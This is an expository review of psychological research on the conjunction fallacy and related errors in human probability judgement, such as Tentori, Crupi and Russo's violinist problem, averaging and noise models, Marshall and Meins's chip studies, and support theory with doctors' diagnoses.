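People also seem to be better at judging confirmation than probability. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes a 2016 study in which 200 students at University College London answered personal questions, such as whether they could ski or liked cigars. From the answers, the researchers calculated the probability of each attribute among male and female students, and how much knowing a student's sex changed that probability (confirmation). Other students from the same university then judged both quantities for 56 combinations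 of sex and attribute, twice, 7 to 10 days apart. Their confirmation judgements were more accurate and more stable than their probability judgements, and predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgements.

A similar error occurs in problems without a conjunction. Russo discusses a 1990 experiment in which people learned that robins have an ulnar artery. Most participants who judged the strength of the evidence thought this was a better reason to believe that birds have one than that ostriches do, which is defensible. Others judged how probable the conclusions were, and rated the one about birds more probable. But ostriches are birds, so that conclusion cannot be more probable than the one about ostriches. Some people may have taken "birds" to mean typical birds, which weakens the example.

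### Music lessons and umbrellas

The Linda problem cannot show whether confirmation matters more than probability, because the sketch makes "feminist" both probable and well confirmed. Owning black shoes, by contrast, is very probable because almost all women do, but nothing in Linda's sketch makes it more probable. "Bank teller who owns black shoes" does not seem especially likely.

Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, turned this thought experiment into four real ones. In one problem, participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three statements:

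1. O. is an expert mountaineer.
2. O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
3. O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most participants judged that the degree supported "gives music lessons" more than "owns an umbrella". They also judged that O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, since almost everyone owns an umbrella. Of the people who made the error, 83% chose the music lessons and 17% chose the umbrella. If a probable detail made a conjunction attractive, most errors should have involved the umbrella.

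A second problem gave no introductory information, only the statements that M. is Swiss, that M. is Swiss and can ski, and that M. is Swiss and has a driving licence. Being Swiss supports being able to ski more strongly than it supports having a driving licence, but having a licence is more probable. Skiing was involved in 79% of the errors and the licence in 21%. Tentori, Crupi and Russo concluded that confirmation of the added event, rather than its probability, is a major cause of the fallacy.

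The percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how many people made an error. Each person also chose only one statement, so the question would not have revealed whether someone who chose the music lessons also ranked the mountaineer with an umbrella above the mountaineer. The results do show that a very probable detail is much less attractive than a fitting one.

*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes a 2018 study in which Crupi and colleagues asked 82 experienced internists about a man with chronic anaemia whose red blood cells were of normal size. Thalassaemia trait, an inherited condition, typically makes the cells small, and alcoholism typically makes them large. Normal cells therefore count against either condition alone, but the effects of the two together could cancel out. Of the doctors, 68% ranked the combination above thalassaemia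 trait, 60% ranked it above alcoholism, and 49% ranked it above both. The list also included "thalassemia trait and no alcoholism", so the doctors had little reason to read "thalassemia trait" as excluding alcoholism.

Evidence can support a combination while counting against both of its parts, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10,000 anaemic men include 1,000 with the trait and 1,000 with alcoholism, and that 100 of these men have both. Red cells are of normal size in 80 of the men with both, 90 of the 900 with only the trait, 90 of the 900 with only alcoholism, and 4,740 of the rest. Among the 5,000 men with normal cells, 1.6% have both conditions, up from 1% of all the men. Only 3.4% have the trait, down from 10%, and the same is true of alcoholism. The combination is still less probable than either part, but it is the only one of the three that the normal result supports.

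Besides confirmation, a model based on the mathematics of quantum theory can also fit the 2013 results. Tentori, Crupi and Russo thought they had ruled it out too, but Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2015) showed in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory* that it can reproduce the pattern. The model represents a person's beliefs as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. An answer is more probable the more closely the arrow points in its direction. If the person thinks about feminism first, the arrow turns and may then point more closely towards "bank teller" than it did before. With suitable numbers, the model gives .07 for "bank teller", .29 for "feminist bank teller" and .06 for a bank teller with black shoes.

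Busemeyer and colleagues get this result by assuming that people can think about shoes and jobs together but have to think about feminism and jobs one after the other. They acknowledge that their model needs more assumptions than the confirmation account, and they chose the numbers to match a known pattern. Their reply therefore shows that the quantum model is possible but gives little reason to prefer it.

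### Relevance to the conversation

A simpler objection is that people may have avoided the umbrella because it was irrelevant. Anyone reading about a violinist's career might wonder whether O. teaches, but would have no reason to wonder about an umbrella. Chung, Dorst, Mandelkern and Mascarenhas (2025) point out in *The conjunction fallacy* that, throughout the 2013 experiments, the confirmed details fitted the topic or question under discussion, while the probable but unconfirmed ones did not.

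A change of setting can make the same detail relevant. Suppose the staff of a lost-property office are discussing who might have left an umbrella on a train. They now want to know whether O. owns one, although the violin degree makes this no more probable than before. In two experiments based on this principle, Chung and colleagues made the added event relevant without changing its probability or its degree of confirmation, and the fallacy became more common.

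This result weakens the main evidence for the confirmation account, because some of the difference between music lessons and umbrellas may be due to relevance. Confirmation may still have an effect, since Chung and colleagues varied relevance and kept confirmation the same. An experiment could test this effect by comparing two added events that are equally relevant and equally probable, only one of which the evidence supports.

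One of the 2013 problems comes close to this. According to Busemeyer and colleagues, it concerned a Russian woman who might live in New York, and the added events were that she was an interpreter and that she was not. Both events concern the same subject, and the results again favoured the confirmed one. But people seldom mention a job that somebody doesn't have, so the two statements may not have seemed equally natural. The anaemia problem is also hard to explain by relevance alone, because every option on the doctors' list was a possible diagnosis.

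### Do people who see more support make more errors?

If confirmation causes the fallacy, people who think the evidence strongly supports the added event should commit the fallacy more often. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, tested this with 80 students and university staff. Participants gave probabilities from 0 to 100 for the events in five problems, including Linda, Bill, the violinist and the heart attack. They then marked on a scale how much each piece of information strengthened or weakened the relevant hypothesis. Between 33% and 44% committed the fallacy, depending on the problem.

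Tentori, Crupi and Russo had proposed that three relations matter in problems with a description. For Linda, they predicted that the error would be more common the less the sketch supports "bank teller", the more it supports "feminist" given that she is a bank teller, and the more being a bank teller supports "feminist". In the problems about Linda, Bill and the violinist, only support for the less likely event ("bank teller" in Linda's case) had a consistent effect in the predicted direction. Support for the added event, which is central to the theory, did not significantly predict who made the error. It did predict how probable people thought the added event was, so the ratings were not just noise. A statistical model using all three ratings correctly identified only 19% of the errors.

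The results were better for the theory in two problems without a description, one about heart attacks and age and one about youth and athletics. The effect of confirmation fell just short of statistical significance in a simple analysis. It was significant in an analysis that allowed for differences between people, although its strength varied from person to person. Confirmation would presumably cause the error by raising the probability people give the conjunction, but people who saw more confirmation did not give it a significantly higher probability.

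These findings don't directly contradict the violinist experiment, because Fisk and colleagues compared people, while the 2013 experiments compared details. One person may give higher ratings than another without finding the evidence stronger, and everyone may still be drawn more to a detail about music lessons than to one about umbrellas. But the confirmation account has more support as a theory of which details mislead people than of who will be misled.

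### Measuring how well a story holds together

Story coherence seems harder to define than confirmation, but probability theory offers a way to measure one part of it. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed comparing how often statements are true together with how often they would be if they were unrelated:

coherence of A and B = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

The coherence score for three statements is the probability that all three are true divided by the product of their separate probabilities. Unrelated statements score 1, statements that support each other score more, and conflicting statements score less. Adding a statement raises this score if the others make it even slightly more probable. Trpin and Hartmann (2024), in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, describe a revision by Jönsson and Shogenji (2019), which takes the square root of the score when there are three statements.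 A third statement then raises the score only if it is more closely connected to the other two than they are to each other.

In the imaginary city, Linda's sketch fits 1% of the women, 2% are bank tellers, and 0.022% are bank tellers who fit the sketch. The coherence of the sketch and "bank teller" is therefore 0.00022 / (0.01 × 0.02), or 1.1. Suppose that 10% of the women are feminists, the same share as among the bank tellers. Adding "feminist" gives 0.0002 / (0.01 × 0.02 × 0.10), or 10, and taking the square root gives a coherence of about 3.2. The story becomes much more coherent, so Jönsson and Shogenji would expect the fallacy.

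The same formula works for the heart-attack problem, which has no sketch for the added detail to match. Taking part in a survey does not change the probability that Mr F. has had a heart attack, so those two statements score 1. Suppose that 8% of the men have had a heart attack, 30% are over 55, and both are true of 6%. Adding that Mr F. is over 55 gives 0.06 / (0.08 × 0.30), or 2.5, so the score is the square root, about 1.6. Adding the age of Mr G., an unrelated man, leaves the score at 1. Coherence therefore explains why moving the age to Mr G. halved the error rate, but not why 29% of people still made the error.

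Jönsson and Shogenji present this as an advantage over the confirmation account, which needs one rule when the support comes from a description and another when it comes from the other event. But Trpin and Hartmann show that their account is also about confirmation. The score for three statements equals the score for two multiplied by a further ratio, in this case 1.1 × 9.1 = 10. The square root exceeds 1.1 only if the further ratio does, so the account predicts the fallacy when

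P(feminist given teller and sketch) / P(feminist) > P(teller given sketch) / P(teller)

The left side, 9.1, measures how strongly the rest of the story confirms "feminist", and the right side, 1.1, measures how strongly the sketch confirms "bank teller".

The violinist experiment fits coherence as well as it fits confirmation, since a violin degree and a love of mountains are connected with music lessons but hardly with umbrellas. *Coherence and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2025), published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, considers how people rate a single event and a combination of events after reading about an introductory event. Finding more errors in more coherent stories would not be enough to favour coherence over confirmation, because the two usually rise together. A test would have to hold confirmation constant, and relevance too, because a detail that fits a story well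 is usually also relevant.

### Explanation as a further rival

Trpin and Hartmann think that people are really judging how well one thing explains another. Their example is an egg that has hatched. They expect most people to think "the egg was fertilized and a hen was brooding on it" more probable than "a hen was brooding on it", because the combination explains the chick better. In their model, fertilisation makes brooding more likely, brooding makes hatching more likely, and fertilisation makes no further difference to hatching once we know that a hen sat on the egg. With the probabilities they assume, adding fertilisation always lowers the coherence score, so the coherence account does not predict the fallacy. They argue that the confirmation account does not predict it either.

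Trpin and Hartmann have not tested the example, and it has a flaw. An unfertilised egg will not hatch even if a hen sits on it, so the chick is conclusive evidence of fertilisation even if we already know that a hen sat on the egg. The confirmation account would then predict that "fertilized" makes the combination attractive. Trpin and Hartmann say that a real experiment might need a different example.

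Their own measure compares how well a hypothesis coheres with the evidence and how well it would cohere with the opposite of the evidence:

explanatory power = (C − C′) / (C + C′)

C is how well the hypotheses cohere with what happened, and C′ is how well they cohere with its not having happened. Trpin and Hartmann calculate both with a measure that compares the statements' overlap to the overlap they would have if they were unrelated. With the probabilities they choose, the measure predicts the usual error for Linda and for Peter, the college runner.

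The measure lets the researcher choose which statements count as the explanation and which as the things to explain. For Linda, Trpin and Hartmann treat the sketch as the explanation of her job and politics. For Peter, they treat his earlier times and his fast second half-mile as the explanation of a mile under 4 minutes. Both choices are reasonable, but a theory that allows either direction can fit more results than one that fixes the direction in advance. Trpin and Hartmann have not yet worked out the general conditions under which adding a statement increases explanatory power.

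### A more precise form of representativeness

*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* calls confirmation a formal and more general version of representativeness. This description is fair for the Linda problem, where the best-known formal definition of representativeness is itself a measure of confirmation. The confirmation formula also improves the theory, because it predicts which details will have no effect. Similarity is less definite, since any feature Linda shares with a group, such as the type of shoes she wears, could make her more similar to it.

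But the formula does not describe how people reach their answers. They may judge confirmation by noticing resemblance, much as Tenenbaum and Griffiths suggested for their own measure. Resemblance is less helpful in the anaemia patient's case, and the doctors probably reasoned about what each condition does to red blood cells.

People may think it more likely that all sofas have backs than that all uncomfortable handmade sofas have backs, although the second claim must be true if the first is. *Shogenji's measure of justification and the inverse conjunction fallacy* (2013) argues that measures of confirmation have difficulty explaining this error because the problems give no explicit evidence. A simple explanation based on representativeness is that having a back seems more typical of sofas in general than of uncomfortable handmade ones. The formal accounts therefore make part of the idea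 of representativeness precise, but they do not replace all of it.

An experiment could separate the explanatory account from the other two if it used a better causal chain than the egg example. Suppose people are told that a car skidded and are asked whether it is more probable that the road was wet, or that it had rained that morning and the road was wet. Rain affects skidding only by making the road wet. Suppose also that it rains on 30% of mornings, the road is wet after 60% of rainy mornings and 10% of dry ones, and cars skid on 1 in 100 trips on a wet road and 1 in 10,000 on a dry one.

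| | Wet road | Rain and wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the skid | .25 | .18 |
| Probability given the skid | .97 | .70 |
| Confirmation (difference) | .72 | .52 |
| Coherence with the skid | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Explanatory power | .60 | .67 |

Confirmation and coherence both favour the wet road alone, while Trpin and Hartmann's measure favours the combination. If most people chose the combination, without taking "the road was wet" to mean that it was wet for some reason other than rain, the explanatory account would have passed a test that the other two failed. If few people chose it, the result would be harder to interpret, because rain is the obvious cause of a wet road and Tversky and Kahneman expected obvious causes to add little.

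## Averaging, noise and sampling as rival explanations

People commit the conjunction fallacy even when the added detail doesn't fit a description, a cause or a piece of evidence, as the explanations so far all require. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, describe a 1991 study in which Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen asked about the eyes and hair colour of aliens on imaginary planets. Participants had no stereotype of these aliens, yet they committed the fallacy as often as in Linda-type problems whose parts were equally probable. The research also used conjunctions about two different people, such as "Linda is active in the feminist movement and Bill plays jazz for ...". Nobody can be a typical member of that combination, but the error was just as common as in the ordinary problems. It may therefore arise from the way people combine two probabilities,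 whatever the probabilities are about.

### Averaging the parts

One proposal is that people take an average. According to Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, they estimate the probability of a conjunction by a weighted average of its parts, in which the lower probability counts for more:

judged P(A and B) = w × P(A) + (1 − w) × P(B)

Here A is the less probable event and w is between .5 and 1. Suppose someone gives "bank teller" a probability of .1 and "feminist" a probability of .8. If w is .7, the judged probability of the conjunction is (.7 × .1) + (.3 × .8), or .31, whereas the conjunction rule allows at most .1.

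Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) link this habit of averaging to the fact that people can take in only a little information at a time. They do not deny that people respond to similarity, so Linda's resemblance to a feminist could still be the source of the .8. Averaging can also work quite well. Sundh and Denrell point out in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates* that when people know the separate probabilities only roughly, a weighted average correlates better with the true joint probability than their product does. The averages are too high, but they tend to rank conjunctions correctly.

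In the first experiment of *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), 29 students in Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, each with its own mixture of solid and striped ones. The students then estimated the probability of drawing a certain marble from one box, or certain marbles from two. About half of their answers broke the conjunction rule, although the task involved no story or description of a person. They overestimated conjunctions by .18 on average. With more experience of the boxes, the order of their estimates became more accurate, but the estimates were still .17 too high. For most students, a weighted average of the separate probabilities predicted the answers better than multiplying them did. In a second experiment, memory aids for the separate probabilities reduced the overestimation.

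Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, also found an error rate of 50%. They asked 213 residents of Uppsala to judge randomly paired claims about geography, such as one about the populations of France and Peru and another about those of Sweden and Estonia. People with better number skills made slightly fewer errors. The 50% rate is less striking than it looks, because both studies counted an error whenever the conjunction got a higher probability than at least one of its parts, which would happen two times in three if people wrote down random numbers.

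An average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it, so averaging does not explain why people sometimes rank a conjunction above both of its parts, as in the problem about Peter, the runner. In a 1996 study by Fisk and Pidgeon, which Costello and Watts reanalyse, 9% of all answers had this pattern, and 19% did when both parts were likely.

Averaging also predicts too many errors in other problems. Unless the two parts are equally probable, the average of their probabilities is higher than the lower one, so everyone should make the error every time. Random variation in people's answers would reduce the rate, but only to about 50%. Fisk and Pidgeon found an average rate of 30% when both parts were unlikely, and a rate below 7% in one such problem.

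The formula uses only the two events' separate probabilities and doesn't account for any connection between them, so it cannot explain why moving the age from Mr F. to Mr G. halved the error rate in the heart-attack problem. Winman and colleagues accept that a second mechanism also contributes to the error, and identify it as inductive confirmation.

### Noise in memory

Costello and Watts think that people's basic method is sound. To judge how probable an event is, a person recalls or imagines a number of cases and counts those in which it happens. But memory is unreliable, and there is a chance d of misreading each case, either by counting it when the event did not happen or by missing it when the event did. If the true probability is p, then

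average estimate = (1 − d) × p + d × (1 − p) = (1 − 2d) × p + d

Suppose d, the chance of misreading a remembered case, is .1, and the true probability is .05 for "bank teller" and .04 for "feminist bank teller". If a person remembers 1,000 women, 50 are bank tellers. The person correctly counts 45 of them and wrongly adds 95 of the other 950, which makes 140, or .14. For feminist bank tellers, the count is 36 plus 96, or .132. The misreadings raise both estimates and bring them closer together, so random variation can easily reverse their order. If the person uses a separate set of 100 cases for each estimate, the estimate for "feminist bank teller" is higher about four times in ten.

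In the marble experiment, estimates moved towards the middle, as the formula predicts. Students' estimates averaged .83 for an event with a probability of .95, and .24 for one with a probability of .05.

Noise also explains which conjunctions produce the most errors. If one event is very likely, the conjunction is almost as probable as the other event, and small variations in the estimates will often reverse their order. Fisk and Pidgeon found an average error rate of 61% when one part was likely and the other unlikely, compared with 37% for two likely parts and 30% for two unlikely ones. Noise can also explain the heart-attack problem, because the connection with age raises the true probability of the conjunction and brings it closer to that of a heart attack alone.

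The noise account also predicts that the effects of noise should cancel in certain sums. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). If people misread all four kinds of event equally often, their estimates should satisfy this equation on average. Costello and Watts asked 83 people about the weather in Ireland, such as how often it is cold, windy, both, or at least one of the two. The two sides of the equation differed by only .007 on average. But supporters of averaging derive the same result from their own model, so this finding can't be used to choose between the two accounts.

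### Error rates above half

Equal noise cannot explain the Linda problem. It never raises the average estimate for the conjunction above the average for its part, so no more than half of people should make the error. Costello and Watts therefore assume that people misread conjunctions more often than single events, because recognising a feminist bank teller takes two decisions. If d is .12 for the conjunction, its average estimate is (.76 × .04) + .12, or about .150. This is above the .14 for "bank teller", so the error becomes more common than the correct answer. But with 100 cases for each estimate, the error rate is only about 54%. An error rate of 85% would require a d of about .17 for conjunctions.

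A 2009 study by Zhao, Shah and Osherson provides some evidence for the extra noise. Participants looked at sets of coloured shapes and estimated the probability of picking, say, a red shape or a red square. Their estimates for conjunctions generally varied more from person to person and were further from the truth than their estimates for single properties. However, noise does not explain why the average estimates in two experiments were .50 and .51 when the true probability of the conjunction was .4. Noise can pull the average from .4 towards .5 but never beyond it, and the average would reach .5 only if people were guessing.

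Costello and Watts also ran a computer simulation of Fisk and Pidgeon's study, and the simulated error rates correlated with the real ones at .95. The program chose the best-fitting true probability for each of 29 conjunctions, within the narrow limits set by probability theory. As they acknowledge, this shows that the model can match the results, not that it would have predicted them. The fit was worst on the results that matter most for testing the theory. For the problem with the highest error rate, the simulation gave 66% instead of the observed 84%. The simulation also rated the conjunction as more probable than both of its parts in only 1.5% of cases, compared with the 9% that Fisk and Pidgeon observed.

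If noise causes the error, people with noisier judgement should make it more often. The Basel students estimated every probability twice in each block of the experiment, so Nilsson and colleagues could measure how much each student's answers varied. Students whose answers varied more did not make more errors (the correlations were −.002 and .084), but fewer than 30 students took part, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Costello and Watts report that people with higher estimated noise did make more errors in their own experiments.

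### Small samples and quantum models

People could produce the same estimates without misreading anything. In the Bayesian sampler, a model that Zhu, Sanborn and Chater published in 2020, a person imagines a few cases and then allows for having imagined so few. If none of eight imagined women is a bank teller, it would be rash to conclude that Linda cannot be one. The person therefore acts as if there had been one more case with the event and one more without it, and answers 1/10 instead of 0. In this simple version,

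estimate = (cases with the event + 1) / (all cases + 2)

With eight cases, an event whose true probability is .05 gets an average estimate of (0.4 + 1)/10, or .14, the same as the noise formula gives when d is .1. Conjunctions take more effort to imagine, so people may stop after fewer cases. With six cases, a conjunction whose true probability is .04 gets an average estimate of (0.24 + 1)/8, or .155, which is higher than the .14 for the single event. We cannot tell from average estimates alone whether people are misreading cases or sensibly correcting for a small sample.

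Quantum models borrow the mathematics of quantum theory without claiming that quantum physics affects the brain. In these models, thinking about Linda's feminism first can make "bank teller" seem more probable. If a person can consider both questions together, the models agree with ordinary probability theory. Costello and Watts object that the only reason to expect quantum effects is that they fit the data, whereas all reasoning is subject to noise. Quantum models also don't allow a conjunction to be more probable than whichever event the person considers first, so, like averaging, they have trouble explaining answers that rate the conjunction above both of its parts.

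### Poker chips and personalities

If one process causes the error everywhere, people who make it in the Linda problem should also make it in games of chance. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, tested this in three studies with a total of 288 psychology undergraduates and 219 children.

In the adults' game, a single player must draw a poker chip of a certain colour from a bag, while the two players on a rival team must each draw that colour from their own bags. One team member's bag always has the same mixture of chips as the single player's, so the team can never have the better chance. The students rated each side's chance of winning from 0 to 100, and made the error if they rated the team's chance higher.

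| Single player's chance of drawing the colour | Team members' chances | Chance that both draw it | Errors, study 1 | Errors, study 2 | Errors, study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% and 25% | 19% | 20% | 31% | 28% |
| 25% | 25% and 75% | 19% | 60% | 55% | 72% |
| 75% | 75% and 75% | 56% | 27% | 42% | 42% |
| 25% | 25% and 25% | 6% | 30% | 43% | 43% |

In all three studies, students made the most errors when the single player had a poor chance and one member of the team had a good one. Marshall and Meins think this fits representativeness, if a good chance of drawing the right colour makes a side look like a winner. But averaging and noise predict the same order. With a weight of .7 on the lower chance, a team with chances of 75% and 25% averages 40%, which is higher than a single player's chance of 25% but lower than one of 75%. When all three players have the same chance, the team's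 average equals the single player's chance. Noise should produce the most errors where the true chances are closest. The team is 6 percentage points behind in the second row, 19 in the last two rows and 56 in the first.

The students also rated statements about Linda, Bill and other characters. In the second study they did this twice, first knowing only the character's name and then after reading a description. The description raised the error rate from 13–21% to 40–49%, depending on the character. Rates also varied widely between studies. For Linda, with a description, they were 37%, 45% and 67%, although all the students came from the same university. Marshall and Meins could not explain the difference.

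Students who made more errors about chips tended to make more about personalities, but only slightly. The correlations were .24, .22 and .19 in the three studies, and the last was not statistically significant. Even at the highest correlation, one kind of error accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

### Children

For the children, Marshall and Meins replaced the players with blindfolded teddy bears that drew plastic bricks from boxes. The children said which team would win first. All three age groups (4 and 5, 7 to 9, and 10 and 11) did about as well as guessing would, and changing the proportions of bricks made no clear difference.

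In the personality task, children used a scale of faces, from sad to happy, to judge whether a pupil such as Jack might tell a new teacher that he likes vegetables, that he plays sports, or both. In the second study, after a story about each pupil, the error rate was between 41% and 51% among 4- and 5-year-olds, between 74% and 89% among 7- to 9-year-olds, and between 76% and 94% among 10- and 11-year-olds. If children judge by representativeness, errors should increase with age, because children have to learn what types of people there are before they can judge by type. But the 7- to 9-year-olds made the error 59% to 83% of the time when they knew only a pupil's name, so the stories cannot account for all of the errors.

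The two kinds of error were unrelated in the younger groups. Among 10- and 11-year-olds, they correlated at .45. Marshall and Meins take this as a sign that children of this age start to use the same process for both tasks, possibly representativeness. The group had only 33 children, so the true correlation could be much lower. The shared process could also be averaging, which children could apply to both bricks and classmates.

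### Thinking aloud

People who rely on quick impressions should do better when something slows them down. In the third study, 76 students first solved problems in silence and then solved more while thinking aloud. Errors about personalities fell from an average of 2.11 out of 3 to 1.82, a small but statistically significant drop. Errors about chips barely changed, from 1.87 out of 4 to 1.72. Marshall and Meins conclude that quick, heuristic thinking may cause the errors about personalities but not those about chips.

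The design makes this hard to establish. Students always solved the silent problems first, so practice may have helped, and the personality problems they solved aloud were different. Two of these had error rates of 65% and 68%, close to the rates for the silent problems, while the third, about a woman called Lisa, had a rate of 49%. This one easier problem could therefore explain most of the improvement.

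### Moving objects and learned shapes

Many psychologists think that people predict physical events by running rough mental simulations and counting how often each outcome occurs. Someone who does this with a single set of simulations cannot break the conjunction rule, because every run in which a ball is hit and lands on the grass is also a run in which it lands on the grass.

In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020) found that people break the conjunction rule. They showed 60 people short clips of a pink sphere falling towards a hole while a cannonball flew across its path. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. On average, participants gave a 37.4% chance that the sphere would end up on the grass, but a 44.7% chance that the cannonball would hit it and it would then end up on the grass. Participants saw each clip twice, once with each question, and hardly anyone noticed the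 repetition. A second experiment with 180 people found a gap of about the same size even when the question asked how likely it was "that both will happen".

A third experiment extended the result to other scenes, including still pictures of block towers. Participants thought it more likely that a certain block was heavy and the tower would stay standing (45%) than that the tower would stay standing (40%). However, *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that some of its new set-ups did not produce the error.

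Noise does not easily explain the cannonball result. Under Costello and Watts's formula, people would have to misread at least 29% of the conjunctions to reach an average of 44.7%, far more than the 5% to 9% that fits their other data. Ludwin-Peery et al. suggest that people may combine their simulations in a biased way, as in the Bayesian sampler, or may abandon simulation for a heuristic. They doubt that representativeness is relevant, since there is no obvious stereotype to match. But a collision explains how the sphere could miss the hole, so the problem resembles the one about Poland, in which an added cause made the outcome seem more likely.

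*The conjunction fallacy in perception* (Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger, 2026) reports that conjunction errors were rare in an experiment where 41 people learned which abstract visual features tended to appear together in a stream of images. The participants could identify the typical features, so they had learned what was representative, but making a feature more or less representative had no significant effect on their errors. In a second experiment, with 56 people and images that varied in colour, shape and pattern, error rates approached those of the classic problems only when participants had to rank many statements at once or keep their earlier estimates in mind. The rate dropped when they judged only one conjunction and one of its parts.

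Molnár and colleagues conclude that task demands matter more than representativeness. That may be true of shapes, but it does not apply to the Linda problem, because most students made the error even when the problem had only two options.

### One error or several?

People do not need representativeness to make the error, since they make it about marbles, poker chips and unknown aliens. Representativeness still seems to matter when there is a person to judge. In Marshall and Meins's second study, the average error rate rose from 18% before students read the descriptions to 44% afterwards. Averaging could explain this increase if the descriptions made one part of a conjunction seem likely and the other unlikely. Resemblance would then affect people's estimates of the separate probabilities, and the error would come from combining those estimates badly.

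Averaging and noise cannot be the whole explanation, because how well the parts fit together also matters. In the problem about the violinist, owning an umbrella was more probable than giving music lessons, so both averaging and noise predict more errors with the umbrella, but people made far more errors with the music lessons.

Ludwin-Peery (2020), in *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors*, looked for separate causes by giving 200 students 13 problems and comparing the sizes of their errors. Students who made larger errors on problems about health also tended to make larger errors on problems about new laws, such as a renewable energy bill that passes with support from Democrats. Errors on the Bill and Linda problems tended to go with errors on problems about drawing jellybeans or cards. Errors on the cannonball problem had little relation to either group. Ludwin-Peery suggests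 that a convincing story misleads people in the health and law problems, and that representativeness misleads them in the Linda and jellybean problems. This explanation is close to the distinction between the quality of a story and fit to a type, but Ludwin-Peery proposed it after seeing the results, and the two groups of errors were moderately related.

Weak correlations are poor evidence for separate causes, because a person's error on any one problem is partly due to chance. In the same study, errors about Linda and Bill correlated at only .26, and hardly anyone thinks those two problems work differently. Errors about chips and errors about personalities correlated about as strongly.

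Experiments that change the problem give better evidence. Removing Linda's description almost eliminates the error, and assigning the age to a different person, Mr G., halves it. The marble problem has no description or causal connection to remove, but reminding people of the separate probabilities made their estimates more accurate. A single mechanism is unlikely to account for all of these effects.

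## When more description raises the probability of the same event

In the conjunction problems, added detail narrows the event, since a flood caused by an earthquake is only one kind of flood. But a longer description can cover the same cases as a shorter one. "A flood caused by an earthquake, a hurricane, a burst dam or anything else" covers every flood. Psychologists call this kind of listing unpacking, and they call the shorter description packed. The two descriptions should get the same probability, but people often give the unpacked one a higher probability, and sometimes a lower one.

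Without "or anything else" at the end of the list, the description would leave out floods with other causes, so its probability could not be higher than that of "a flood".

In the Linda problem, "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" was an unpacked description of this kind. Students may have rated it higher than "bank teller" because they took the extra words as a hint, or because the words drew attention to the bank tellers who are feminists and so fit the sketch.

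### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The evidence may be remembered cases, a resemblance or an argument. If H is the hypothesis and A is its alternative, then

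judged P(H rather than A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s stands for support. Suppose that a forecaster's support is 2 for "a flood" and 98 for "no flood". The judged probability of a flood is 2/100, or 2%. If a list of causes raises the support for a flood to 4, the judged probability becomes 4/102, or 3.9%. It has almost doubled, although the forecaster is judging the same event. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If a list of reasons why there might be no flood raised the support for "no flood" from 98 to 140, the original 2 would give only 2/142, or 1.4%.

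The theory's main assumption is that unpacking a description generally increases its support. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, compare this to the measured length of a coastline, which increases as the map becomes more detailed. In their account, a list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and draw more attention to those they already had in mind. Someone estimating the chance that a trial will not end in a guilty verdict, for example, may forget that the jury could fail to agree. In an experiment that Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai describe in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, people gave a higher probability to "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to the absence of a guilty verdict.

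Judgements are subadditive when people give a whole a lower probability than the sum of its parts. Psychologists also use the term when people give a packed description a lower probability than an unpacked description of the same event. Support theory predicts that judgements of two opposite outcomes will add up to 100%, because the formula divides both by the same total. With three or more outcomes, the sum can be higher. Suppose three candidates for a job seem equally strong, each with a support of 10. Someone who judges one candidate's chances compares that 10 with the support for "one of the others". *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) explains that packing alternatives together reduces their support, so the other two may get 15 instead of 20. The candidate's judged chance is then 10/25, or 40%, and the three candidates' chances add up to 120%.

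### Doctors and mechanics

Redelmeier and colleagues tested these predictions with doctors and medical students. They told 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old actress with 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%.

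"None of the above" on the short list covers the same cases as the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long list. The doctors gave these cases a probability of 50% with the short list and a total of 69% with the long one. The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%, which offset most of that increase. Few doctors can have forgotten appendicitis, a textbook cause of pain in that place, so the long list probably raised the total at least partly by drawing attention to it.

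Another problem left even less to remember. The researchers described a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv, each of whom judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

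The four outcomes cover every possibility and do not overlap, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the physicians' average estimates add up to 164%. The physicians almost certainly had not forgotten that patients may live for different lengths of time. They also knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint that the outcome they were given was likely.

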